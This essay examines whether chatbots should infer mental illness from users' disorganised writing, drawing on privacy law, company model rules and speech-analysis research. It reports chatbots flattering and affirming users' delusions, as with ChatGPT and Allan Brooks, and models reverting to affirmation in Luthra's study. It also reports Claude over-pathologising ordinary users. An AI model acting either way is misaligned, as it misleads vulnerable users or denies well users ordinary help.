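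Some predictions were close to the true scores but still failed to identify which adolescents were having more trouble than others. This is good evidence that a model with a huge archive of messages still needs to ask the person. It is less direct evidence about thought disorder, because the study concerned the content of messages and excluded anyone in a current manic or psychotic episode.

Defenders of inference can reasonably say that credibility should sometimes fall. If the landlord is imaginary, believing the woman may feed a delusion, and Fricker objects to prejudice, not to weighing evidence properly. But disorganised form is weak evidence that a particular claim is false. Most of what Bleuler's patient told his mother was probably true, even though the letter was disorganised. The model would do better to judge the landlord story by its plausibility and by what the woman says when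 asked about it.

### Saying less, or leaving

People who expect someone to judge their mental health may hide their symptoms. In *Importance of Anonymity to Encourage Honest Reporting in Mental Health Screening After Combat Deployment* (2011), Warner and colleagues compared US Army soldiers' answers on the routine post-deployment screening with answers on an anonymous survey. Soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often on the anonymous survey. About a fifth of those who screened positive for depression or post-traumatic stress said they were uncomfortable answering the routine screening honestly.

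Unlike soldiers, most chatbot users do not risk their careers by answering truthfully, so the effect on them may be far smaller. Still, many people talk to a chatbot because it is not a doctor, an employer or a parent, and they lose some of that advantage if it starts behaving like one.

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) reports that some users feel rejected when a warm, attentive chatbot switches to a scripted disclaimer or a crisis number. Some describe having to "fight with AI to get empathy". The paper argues that cutting distressed people off like this may leave them alone at a bad moment. It draws on users' descriptions and does not measure how many stopped seeking help, so it shows little more than that the reaction exists.

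People have fewer ways to protect themselves from screening for form than from screening for content. A user who hears voices can decide not to mention them, but one whose speech is disorganised cannot simply decide to write in an orderly way. That user's main options are to write less or use a different chatbot.

Defenders of inference reply that a mild, private response should put few people off, and that companies could test this. That is a fair point, and the curiosity of participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues is consistent with it. But which users leave matters more than how many. Someone whose illness already makes them feel watched may react badly to learning that a computer is examining their sentences. Total use could barely fall even if a company lost many of the users it hoped to help.

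### Evidence of harm from false inference

In 2025 users complained that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had begun treating ordinary enthusiasm or theorising as illness. They blamed the "long conversation reminder", instructions that appeared during long chats and told Claude, among other things, to watch for symptoms such as mania and psychosis. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, an angry account of the reminder, Fitzgerald writes that users could read it in Claude's visible reasoning and felt that a partner in their work had turned into a suspicious critic. He also reports that some became reluctant to have long conversations.

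This is weak evidence of harm. Fitzgerald's article is an opinion piece that quotes one user, who complained that every long chat turned into a discussion of the reminders. It describes nobody whom Claude wrongly called ill. The main problem is that complaints, however many, do not give a rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many long conversations took place and in how many of them Claude raised a well user's mental health. People who did not notice the reminder, or were glad of it, had little reason to write about it.

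The reminder also responded to the length of a chat and dealt largely with users' claims and theories, so it is weak evidence about inference from form. Fitzgerald's main remedy also fits poorly with the consent argument. He wants safety mechanisms to work out of sight, which might upset fewer people, but only because they would not know about the monitoring. He would allow monitoring that users notice if they had explicitly agreed to it.

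Unwanted concern for users' wellbeing continued into 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, reports that hundreds of people on Reddit had described Claude telling them to go to bed, and that nobody seemed fully able to explain why. That is more people than Fitzgerald quotes, but neither source gives the total number of users, so we can't tell how common the experience is. Being told to go to bed is also much less harmful than being told that one might be psychotic.

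Researchers have begun to count excessive diagnosis as a distinct fault. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for AI counsellors, includes "overpathologizing" among its types of harm. In one example, a client mentions sometimes feeling nervous around people, and the counsellor calls this a clear sign of a serious psychological disorder. Developers can use this category to measure how often models overpathologize, but not how much it hurts users.

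The gravest harms come from what other people do with an inference. In October 2019 a neighbour in Fort Worth, Texas, saw Atatiana Jefferson's front door open late at night and rang a non-emergency police line. Nothing was wrong, but an officer who came to check on the house shot her dead through a window. A jury later convicted him of manslaughter. Mental illness raises the danger, or at least often accompanies it. The *Washington Post*'s database of fatal police shootings in the United States, begun in 2015, recorded signs of mental illness in roughly a fifth of the people killed.

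These deaths are well documented, but estimating the risk of a welfare check would also require a count of the checks that ended without incident. The connection to chatbots is also indirect, because the notifications that OpenAI has announced go to parents and trusted contacts, not to the police. A frightened parent might still call the police, though, in response to a notification worded with more certainty than a few disjointed paragraphs could justify.

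### Laws that restrict inference

European law is most directly relevant to the privacy argument. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing "data concerning health", which includes mental health, unless an exception applies. Exceptions include explicit consent and protecting the life of someone who cannot consent.

A user who sends a muddled message has not stated anything about their health, but Article 9 of the GDPR may still cover what a company infers from it. In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 on a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online. Some declarations named a spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive by itself, but readers could use it to deduce the official's sexual orientation, so the court held that publishing it counted as processing sensitive data.

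Two later rulings are closer to the chatbot case. In C-252/21 (2023), which concerned Meta, the court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, so a false inference would still be covered. In C-21/23 (2024), it held that the details people enter when they order pharmacy medicines online are health data, even though the medicine might be for somebody else. These rulings make it likely that storing "possible psychosis" against a named account falls under Article 9. It is less clear whether a model's momentary inference would, since none of the three cases involved anything so brief.

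Scoring users would probably also count as profiling under the GDPR, whose definition covers automated use of personal data to analyse or predict a person's health. The European Commission quotes this definition in its guidelines on prohibited AI practices.

The EU's AI Act regulates "emotion recognition systems". The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain that anyone deploying such a system must tell the people exposed to it, a duty that has applied since 2 August 2026. But the category fits less well here than its name suggests, because the definition quoted in the guidelines covers only systems that infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data", meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as a face or a voice.

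Plain text appears to fall outside this definition. According to the law firm CMS, the Commission's earlier guidelines gave inferring emotions from written text as an example of what the Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools does not cover. Freshfields, another law firm, says that keystroke patterns count as biometric data. A chatbot that judged a user's mood from typing rhythm could be covered, while one that drew the same conclusion from the words would not be. Psychosis is not an emotion, so even a voice assistant that listened for disorganised speech might fall outside the definition.

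A practice that falls outside the AI Act may still be illegal under the GDPR, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, did not change this. An amended text of the Act from Osborne Clarke (2026) keeps the clause that, with stated exceptions, leaves the GDPR unaffected.

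IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the amendments give companies more room to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary for finding and reducing bias. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) objects that easier processing is dangerous for groups who already face discrimination. The danger is real, but a developer would have trouble checking whether a detector misreads disabled people without knowing which users are disabled. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR itself. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, these include a clearer account of when data stop being personal.

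The best-known restriction in the United States is narrower than its reputation suggests. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, prohibits licensed professionals from allowing AI to "detect emotions or mental states". It covers therapists, social workers and counsellors, with a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Its definition of "licensed professional" excludes physicians, and it does not directly address general chatbots used for tasks such as planning a holiday.

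Such a chatbot might also fall under another clause of the Act, which bars companies from offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health. A chatbot that told users they showed signs of psychosis would be more likely to meet that definition than one that asked them to explain what they meant. The Act also requires therapists to get a client's specific consent before using AI on a recorded session, and accepting general terms of use does not count.

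In November 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Illinois alongside Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. President Trump had warned states not to regulate AI, but *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that some, including Illinois, were increasingly doing so.

Other state laws require companies to detect users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer them to help. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) describe 12 such laws in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Three are in effect and nine begin in 2027. Several also cover other dangers, such as severe emotional crises or eating disorders. A company can meet the core duty by attending to what users express, without scoring how well their sentences connect.

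### What a ban could cover

The strongest objection to all four arguments is that a competent reader cannot help forming impressions. Anyone who reads the dentist message will wonder for a moment whether the writer is all right. A language model may likewise pick up on signs of the writer's state, because they help it predict a suitable reply. Its developer could train it never to mention these signs, but would find it hard to verify that they didn't influence its replies. A literal ban on inference would be nearly impossible to enforce, and it might produce models that still pick up on the signs but don't mention them.

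This defeats a ban on forming impressions, but not a ban on labelling users, storing the labels or acting on them, and most of the harms above arise at those later stages. Similarly, the Goldwater rule restricts what psychiatrists say about a politician but not what they think. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues made similar distinctions. Some wanted to correct a wrong inference, while others would let an accurate one stand as long as nobody else could use it.

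The credibility argument is harder to address, because an impression can lower the quality of a reply without the model naming or storing it. The woman with the landlord might get shorter, vaguer advice and never learn why. A developer could test for this by sending a model the same tenancy question in neat and disjointed prose, with identical facts, and asking housing lawyers to mark the answers without seeing the questions. Some gap would be understandable, since disjointed messages are harder to follow. But if the model explained the law on landlords' access to the neat writer and gave the disjointed one only a helpline number, difficulty following the message would be a poor explanation on its own.

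## The case for noticing without diagnosing

A more modest rule would let the model notice that something seems wrong, tell the user so, and stop supporting claims there is reason to doubt, without naming a disorder. This falls between banning inference and treating incoherence as a symptom. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rules of roughly this kind, but those rules deal mostly with what users believe and hardly at all with how they write.

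### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude's apps, which are the instructions the model receives before a user's first message. The wellbeing section of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, covers cases where Claude notices signs that someone is "unknowingly experiencing mental health symptoms" such as mania or psychosis. Claude should then avoid reinforcing the relevant beliefs and share its concerns openly, and it can suggest talking to a professional or a trusted person. Anthropic adds that Claude is not a psychiatrist and cannot diagnose anyone.

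Anthropic tells Claude not to ask "safety assessment questions" when it suspects a crisis, presumably meaning the kind a nurse asks to find out whether a patient has a plan for suicide. Anthropic gives no reason, but perhaps it is that a chatbot can't finish the assessment such questions begin, because it can't stay in the room with someone who answers "yes", as a nurse can. Anthropic also tells Claude not to treat reasonable disagreement with it as detachment from reality. That rule would protect the woman with the intrusive landlord when she disagrees with Claude.

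Anthropic arrived at this wording in stages. In its prompts for the 2025 models Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, it told Claude to share its concerns without "sugar coating" them or being infantilizing, and to stay alert for "escalating detachment from reality" even in conversations that began harmlessly. Anthropic had removed both phrases by the 16 April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7, published in its *System Prompts*.

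| Instruction to Claude | 2025 | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid reinforcing the beliefs and share concerns openly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do not "sugar coat" the concerns | Yes | No | No |
| Watch for "escalating detachment from reality" | Yes | No | No |
| Do not treat reasonable disagreement as detachment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do not ask safety-assessment questions | No | Yes | Yes |
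| Do not diagnose anyone | No | No | Yes |
| Validate emotions without validating false beliefs | No | No | Yes |
| Do not recount or audit the conversation | No | No | Yes |

The later versions are gentler and would address some of the complaints about the long conversation reminder. The model must still be vigilant, but for "any mental health issues that might only become clear as a conversation develops", which is broader than detachment from reality and sounds less like an accusation.

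The rule against auditing is the most debatable of the new ones. Under it, Claude should not go back over the conversation or its own earlier behaviour when it raises a concern. This spares the user a list of every odd thing they have typed. But if Claude has praised a user's theory for forty messages, an honest change of course would include an admission such as "I was wrong to call this a breakthrough". Without one, the user may wonder why Claude is suddenly against them.

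None of these versions mentions the form of speech. The signs Claude should look for could include disorganised writing, but the instruction not to reinforce "the relevant beliefs" only makes sense if the user has stated some. In practice, a muddled message is more likely to fall under Anthropic's general advice on conversation. The November version tells Claude to try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. This is sensible when someone forgets to say which spreadsheet they meant, but with the dentist message it encourages the cheerful guess about appointments that supporters of detection complain about.

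Another new line in the November prompt supports the opposite approach. When a person is in crisis or expressing distress, Claude should put their wellbeing ahead of the task, because "a fluent and on-topic response can still cause harm". "Fluent and on-topic" fairly describes a chatbot's reply to a disorganised message. But the writer of the dentist message expresses no distress, so the rule would probably not apply.

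### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania on 27 October 2025. In that version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to try to recognise possible signs of either, and to affirm a user's emotional experience without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief that might lead to distress. Users and outside developers can't switch this rule off because it has "root" authority. In a separate section, OpenAI tells the model to avoid providing diagnoses.

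Anthropic mostly states principles, while OpenAI adds worked examples. In one, a user says that television newscasters can read their thoughts. In the approved reply, the model suggests that minds sometimes find patterns in coincidences, and asks whether the newscasters have ever failed to mention what the user was thinking. In a second version, the user is becoming stressed and wants reasons the newscasters might be targeting them. In the approved reply, the model declines to give any, suggests talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts, and provides a crisis line in case the user feels unsafe.

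The third example concerns mania. A user who has gone two nights without sleep feels close to "universal truths" and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply offers no flights, but mentions the lack of sleep and the possibly impulsive decision, and encourages the user to rest and talk to someone. I think this is the best of the three replies because it bases its concern on things the user has just said, which the user can check and dispute.

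The newscaster replies are weaker. The first says "it really seems like you've noticed a strong link" between the user's thoughts and the broadcasts, and "noticed" implies that the link exists. The second says that the experience "can be a symptom", which is a clinical inference even though it names no illness. So one of OpenAI's own examples of a good answer leans slightly towards endorsing the belief, and the other leans slightly towards diagnosis. A deployed model will probably do both more often.

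OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and on 29 October it reorganised the document around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text philosophically and practically similar to the old, but that judgement was about the whole document, and the rule on delusions may still have changed. Mowshowitz quotes a new passage in which OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. The passage is about following instructions, but the warning could also apply to a model that privately decides what mental state someone is in.

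In all three of the 2025 examples, the concern comes from what the user claims or reports. The Iceland message jumps about a little, but it would be worrying even if it were written in perfect paragraphs.

### Acknowledging the experience without endorsing the belief

Both companies borrow from a way clinicians talk with people who have delusions. In the radio message from earlier, a user wants help tabulating the broadcasts of their thoughts. A listener could agree and make the table, or argue that radio doesn't work like that. Clinicians generally avoid both, because agreeing may strengthen the belief, while arguing tends to make the person defend it or leave.

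The alternative to diagnosis is to separate what the person feels from what they conclude. Someone who believes a radio station is broadcasting their thoughts to strangers may well be frightened, and the fear is real even if the belief is false. A model might reply, "That sounds frightening. I don't think the station is broadcasting your thoughts, so I don't want to make a table that treats the log as proof. Is there someone you trust who knows how worried you've been?" This acknowledges the experience and withholds agreement without mocking or arguing.

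Similar advice exists for people with no clinical training. For *First Aid Recommendations for Psychosis* (2008), Langlands, Jorm and colleagues asked panels of clinicians, carers and people who had used mental health services how a member of the public should help someone with psychosis. The panels agreed that a helper should recognise that the experiences are real to the person, and should not dismiss or argue about them. This consensus is informed opinion and does not show that people recover sooner when others talk to them this way.

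OpenAI's question about what the newscasters failed to mention resembles cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, in which therapists help a patient examine the evidence for a belief over many sessions. Jauhar and colleagues (2014) pooled trials of the therapy for schizophrenia and found a small benefit for positive symptoms, about a quarter of a standard deviation, which almost disappeared when assessors did not know who had received it. A single question from a chatbot is unlikely to do better than a course of therapy, so avoiding harm is a stronger reason for this style of reply than changing anyone's mind.

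Withholding agreement does not help with a message like the dentist one, which is disorganised but states no doubtful belief. For disorganised speech, the panels consulted by Langlands and colleagues also advised responding simply and succinctly, repeating things if necessary, and giving the person time. A chatbot could follow that advice with anybody, since short, plain sentences also suit a reader who is tired or working in a second language.

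### Three replies to one message

Suppose that a user with no earlier conversations sends a chatbot these three paragraphs:

> My sister's train gets in at six but they've repainted all the platform numbers.
>
> Copper pans are better than steel if you look after them. Nobody looks after them.
>
> It has to be ready by Friday. Can you sort it out?

Each paragraph makes sense, but nothing connects them, and it is unclear what "it" refers to.

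A developer who treats incoherence as a clinical signal might want the model to reply: "I'm finding this hard to follow, and your ideas are jumping around in a way that sometimes happens when a person is unwell. Have you been sleeping? It could be worth seeing a doctor this week." This reply assumes that the gaps come from the user's thinking and not, say, from pasting in the wrong notes. It also assumes that one message is enough evidence to raise the subject of illness, and that a user who is well won't mind much.

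A developer who bars the inference might prefer a reply like "Happy to help. What needs to be ready by Friday? Is it a plan for your sister's visit, something to do with the pans, or something else?" The developer would be assuming that the user has a task in mind and can name it, and relying on somebody else to notice if the user is unwell.

On the intermediate view, the chatbot could write: "I can't see how these three parts fit together, and I don't want to guess. What needs to be ready by Friday? If there's a lot going on at the moment, you can tell me about that too." The first sentence assumes only that the chatbot couldn't follow the message. The last sentence includes a mild guess about the user, worded so that someone who is just busy can take it as ordinary politeness.

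The second and third replies are nearly the same, which suggests that the two views differ little on a single message. Whether they differ further depends on how the user answers. If the user writes "Sorry, wrong window, it's the seating plan", both developers would have the chatbot work on the seating plan. If the user answers with four more paragraphs about copper and platforms, a chatbot that isn't allowed to infer anything can only ask again, while one that is allowed to notice can say, "I'm still having trouble following you, and I'm a little concerned. Is there someone with you, or someone you could ring?"

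A model that can see a user's earlier chats could also point out that they wrote clearly on Monday and incomprehensibly on Thursday, which would give them something concrete to think about or explain. Anthropic's rule against recounting the conversation seems to discourage this, at least if the model treats the comparison as an audit. The rule may well be wrong for a change in how someone writes, even if it is right for a long argument about a theory.

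### Whether noticing is already inferring

Opponents of inference can object that the intermediate view only hides the inference. They are right about Anthropic's wording, because a model cannot notice signs that someone is "unknowingly" manic without suspecting that the person is manic and doesn't know it. Anthropic's rule therefore requires Claude to form that suspicion, even though it forbids Claude to announce a diagnosis.

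The objection is weaker against "I can't see how these three parts fit together", which describes only the text and the reader's difficulty with it. Inference starts with the offer to hear about whatever is going on. A developer who wanted no inference could delete that offer and keep the rest, but the result would differ little from the second reply.

Defenders might answer that a suspicion does little harm if the model gives it up easily. This defense depends on how the model responds when the user disagrees. Anthropic protects "reasonable" disagreement and leaves Claude to judge which disagreements are reasonable. That judgment is easy enough if the dispute is about whether a radio station broadcasts thoughts. But users know better than the model whether they meant three paragraphs to be connected, so an explanation such as "wrong window" should normally be enough for the model to drop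 its suspicion.

### Changing tone without telling the user

A model that notices something can also say nothing about it and become more careful. It might drop the jokes, shorten its answers and stop saying that ideas are interesting. In one respect this is worse than asking an open question, although it looks like the least intrusive option. The user can tell that something has changed but not why, and has no chance to correct a mistake.

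Anthropic's instruction to share concerns openly seems designed to prevent this. But in both 2026 prompts, Anthropic also says that shorter replies are safer if a conversation "feels risky or off". This advice is in a passage about refusing harmful requests, and Anthropic probably did not have confused users in mind. Still, a disorganised message could easily seem "off", and a model that followed the advice would become terse when the user needed a clear explanation.

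OpenAI has gone beyond changing ChatGPT's tone and, according to its release note for 3 October 2025, was routing sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to particular models. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but those who did not ask might notice only that the chatbot seemed different.

A model can make some adjustments without telling the user, such as using shorter sentences, and do no harm. A reasonable test is whether it could give its reason if the user asked. "I'm keeping this short because I'm not sure I've understood you" passes, but "I have stopped praising your ideas because I think you may be psychotic" does not. A model acting on the second reason should have raised its concern earlier and more kindly.

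### Checking the chatbot's replies instead

A developer can avoid many of these problems by checking whether the chatbot's replies inflate or endorse claims that do not deserve it. This does not require a view about the user's mental health.

The best-known example is Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter. Over about three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that they had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, according to the *New York Times*, but ChatGPT kept reassuring him.

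Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts and analysed them in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He used public classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab to automatically label messages for particular behaviours. In a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages, more than 85 percent showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90 percent affirmed his uniqueness. OpenAI could have run the same classifiers during the conversation.

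These percentages have no comparison group. ChatGPT was often flattering in early 2025, so its messages to people planning a wedding might have scored highly too. The classifiers also measured agreement, not accuracy, and agreeing with someone who is right isn't a fault. A useful check would have to assess the claim, such as whether the mathematics works.

Models seem able to criticise delusional claims, but not reliably in the middle of a conversation. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and models from DeepSeek and Qwen on simulated users with delusional claims. Telling a model to be honest, or having it assess itself partway through, produced explicit pushback, but within a few turns the models went back to affirming the claims. When given the same claims in isolation, the model criticised them correctly.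 Luthra suspects that a model's own earlier validation outweighs a brief correction, but has not tested this. The experiments were small and mostly used one model, but they suggest a simple design in which the claim is sent to a fresh copy of the model, without the earlier flattery in its context.

Checking replies would matter most for people like the man in his twenties described in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026). He had no personal or family history of mental illness and began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis. Eight weeks later he had severe mania and believed he could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT had consistently reinforced these beliefs. One case cannot show that the chatbot caused the illness, since mania can itself make people talk far more, including to chatbots. But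 a check on the replies could have flagged the reinforcement without anyone first deciding whether he was ill.

The same approach can be extended to the form of speech. A model that is eager to please might respond to the copper pans and the platform numbers by saying that the user has spotted a profound link between neglect and arrival, though the user wrote nothing of the kind. A check could flag replies that credit the user with a connection or claim absent from their message. In those cases, the model should ask what the user meant.

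Checking a model's replies for endorsed delusions still raises some privacy concerns. If a developer logged which accounts triggered the most warnings, the log would come close to a list of people the developer thinks are deluded. The developer could reduce this risk by correcting the reply and keeping only total counts of warnings across all users.

They also can't detect illness when the chatbot behaves well. If a user's messages become harder to follow over two weeks and the chatbot answers each one with a modest, accurate question, every reply will pass even though nobody has mentioned the change to the user.

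## How accurately software measures thought disorder

A chatbot company would need a way to measure how organised a user's messages are in order to notice that they are becoming harder to follow. Researchers have been building such measures since at least 2007, when Brita Elvevåg and colleagues used a program to score the coherence of speech in schizophrenia. Almost all of this work uses transcripts of recorded speech, so it provides little direct evidence about typed messages. But it shows what software can do in favourable conditions, with consenting participants, standard questions and human ratings to check the software's scores against.

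Published accuracy figures cover three tasks: telling patients from healthy volunteers, tracking how severe someone's thought disorder is, and predicting who will later become psychotic. A program can do well on one and badly on the others. For example, a program that only counted words would separate many patients from volunteers, because patients often say less, but it could not show whether someone who said little was just quiet or had disordered thoughts.

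### Semantic coherence

The most common method tries to detect derailment by looking for neighbouring sentences with unrelated meanings. The program splits a transcript into sentences and replaces each word with a vector, a list of numbers (usually hundreds) learned from a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "sofa" and "armchair", have similar vectors. The program then combines the word vectors into one vector per sentence, for instance by averaging them, and compares each sentence with the next by taking the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

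cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. For a transcript of N sentences, s₁ to s_N, semantic coherence is the average over neighbours:

coherence = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ cos(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁), for i = 1 to N − 1

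Some researchers use the lowest cosine instead of the average, on the theory that a listener's judgement depends mostly on the worst jump.

In this invented example, each vector has only two numbers, one for travel and one for food.

| Sentence | Vector (travel, food) |
|---|---|
| I caught the early train to Leeds. | (5, 0) |
| The buffet car had only cold soup. | (4, 3) |
| Soup needs more salt than people think. | (0, 5) |

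Every vector has a length of 5. The cosine is 20/25 = 0.8 for the first two sentences and 15/25 = 0.6 for the last two, so the average is 0.7 and the minimum is 0.6. Yet the train sentence and the salt sentence have a cosine of 0. The speaker has drifted from one subject to another without any abrupt jump, which is how Andreasen said derailment usually happens. Every link is easy to see in the letter from Bleuler's patient, so it might score quite well.

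Other versions are designed to detect this drift. Some compare each sentence with the one after next, or with the average of everything said so far. A "tangentiality" score compares every sentence with the opening one and measures how quickly the similarity falls. *Automated coherence measures fail to index thought disorder in individuals at risk* (Hitczenko, Cowan and colleagues, 2021) points out that these names can mislead, because both kinds of score are closest to what Andreasen called derailment, not to what she called incoherence or tangentiality.

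### Speech graphs

A speech graph records only which word follows which, not what the words mean. Each different word is a node, and an arrow runs from each word to the next one spoken. "The dog chased the cat and the cat hid" has nine words but six nodes, because "the" and "cat" recur. One can follow the arrows from any of "the", "dog", "chased", "cat" and "and" to any other, but no arrow leads out of "hid".

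Researchers usually measure the size of the largest connected group of nodes. In this example, the group contains all six nodes if they ignore the direction of the arrows, or five if they require a route in both directions between every two nodes. These groups tend to be smaller in people with schizophrenia than in healthy volunteers. They also tend to be smaller when people say less, so researchers often use passages of a fixed length or compare each graph with graphs of the same words in random order.

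### Perplexity

A language model gives a probability to each word that could come next. Perplexity measures how low these probabilities were for the words that the speaker actually used:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)), for i = 1 to N

Here p is the probability of word wᵢ given the words before it. If three words had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their perplexity would be 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Disorganised speech should be harder to predict and so have a higher perplexity.

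Averaging over a long transcript can hide a short lapse. So in *Bigger But Not Better*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated perplexity within a window that moved along each transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and kept either the highest value or the average. In their recorded diaries, whole-transcript perplexity had almost no correlation with rated derailment, but the highest perplexity of any 64-token window had a correlation of up to 0.49.

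### Scoring a rating scale directly

Researchers can also skip these calculations and ask a language model to score a transcript on a clinical rating scale. Unlike a cosine, the model's score could reflect a good reason for a jump, such as a joke or a change in the question. The review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* describes a study by Pugh and colleagues in which GPT and Llama models matched experts on coherence and tangentiality. The models' scores for the same transcript varied between runs, but adjusting their settings and combining several runs reduced the variation.

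### Predicting who will become psychotic

The study that made this field famous, *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths* (Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues, 2015), analyzed the speech of 34 young people at high risk of psychosis, five of whom later developed it. It combined semantic coherence with two measures of grammar, the length of the longest phrase and the use of determiners such as "which". The researchers trained the program on all but one participant, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for everyone. The program classified all 34 correctly. *Automated analysis of recent-onset and prodromal schizophrenia* (Cecchi and Corcoran, 2018), written by two researchers who had worked on the study, reports its accuracy as 100 percent.

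Five cases are too few to support a figure like that. A program that catches only two thirds of future cases would still catch all five about 13 percent of the time. High accuracy is also easy to reach here, since a program that predicted nobody would become psychotic would have been right about 29 of the 34, or 85 percent.

The same team then applied similar methods to interviews that other researchers had collected from a different high-risk cohort (Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues, 2018, *Language disturbance as a predictor of psychosis onset in youth*). The new classifier was 83 percent accurate in that cohort and 79 percent accurate when the team tested it on their original 34 people. *Language abnormalities in schizophrenia* gives the second figure for the test data. Testing the classifier on people whose data had played no part in building it was an improvement. But 79 percent of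 34 is 27 people, two fewer than one would get right by predicting that everybody would stay well. The classifier may still have identified people who developed psychosis, whom that prediction would miss, but accuracy alone cannot show whether it did.

Morgan, Diederen and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Language Processing markers in first episode psychosis*, had less success. They recorded 25 high-risk people in south London, of whom eight became psychotic during an average follow-up of seven years. Of 12 measures, only two speech-graph measures differed between those who became psychotic and the rest, and only after adjustment for IQ. Semantic coherence, which had been central to both earlier studies, did not differ. The study could easily have missed real differences because it had only eight cases, and the two differences it found may be due to chance because it tested 12 measures.

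A 2026 review, *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing*, found only three studies that specifically tested prediction, including those by Bedi and Corcoran. The third, by Rezaii and colleagues, reached 90 percent accuracy, but partly by using how often people mentioned voices and sounds, which is the content of speech rather than its form. *Speech and Language Markers as Longitudinal Predictors of Youth Mental Health*, a 2025 review with wider criteria, included five studies of psychosis. All five found early differences in speech, but they used different markers and methods. There are probably some early signs of psychosis in how people talk, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure them. Clinicians had also already judged the people in these studies to be at high risk, which is not true of most chatbot users.

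### Telling patients from healthy volunteers

Programs usually do better when patients are already ill. Voppel and colleagues studied interviews and found that a measure of how closely words were connected in meaning detected schizophrenia with 86 percent sensitivity and 84 percent specificity, according to the 2026 review of chatbots.

Comparing patients with healthy volunteers favours the software. Morgan and colleagues, for example, chose volunteers who had no psychiatric history or family history of psychosis, and who had spent an average of 18 years in education, compared with 13 for the patients. A program that separates these groups may be detecting differences in schooling, medication or memory as well as illness. When Morgan and colleagues adjusted for how many digits people could hold in mind, every difference between the groups disappeared when people retold stories, though some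 remained when they described pictures.

The task also made a difference. The 16 patients with a first episode of psychosis had lower semantic coherence than the 13 volunteers when they described pictures or retold stories, but the groups did not differ significantly when they talked for ten minutes about anything they liked. The comparison is imperfect because the free talk always came first and had its own recording problems. Still, the measures did worst on the task most like an ordinary conversation.

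Simple measures may do as well as elaborate ones. Stein, Bobrovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-linguistic benchmarking of NLP metrics for psychosis research*, compared 51 measures in 59 German patients and 20 volunteers, and in 31 Russian patients and 30 volunteers. The measures included coherence, speech graphs and perplexity, but also the number of words, the number of sentences and the average sentence length. In both languages, no measure separated patients from volunteers better than the best of these last three, judged by a standard measure of discrimination. The Russian patients averaged 93 words per task, and the Russian volunteers averaged 184.

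But saying little is not specific to psychosis, since the 18 people in the Russian sample with mainly depressive symptoms averaged 96 words. Most of the measures that best distinguished psychosis from health also distinguished depression from health. Both samples were small, and most of the patients had more negative symptoms than positive ones, so Stein and colleagues may have underestimated how well the measures meant to detect derailment work. Even so, a developer who reports that a sophisticated score identifies patients should first show that it does so better than a word count.

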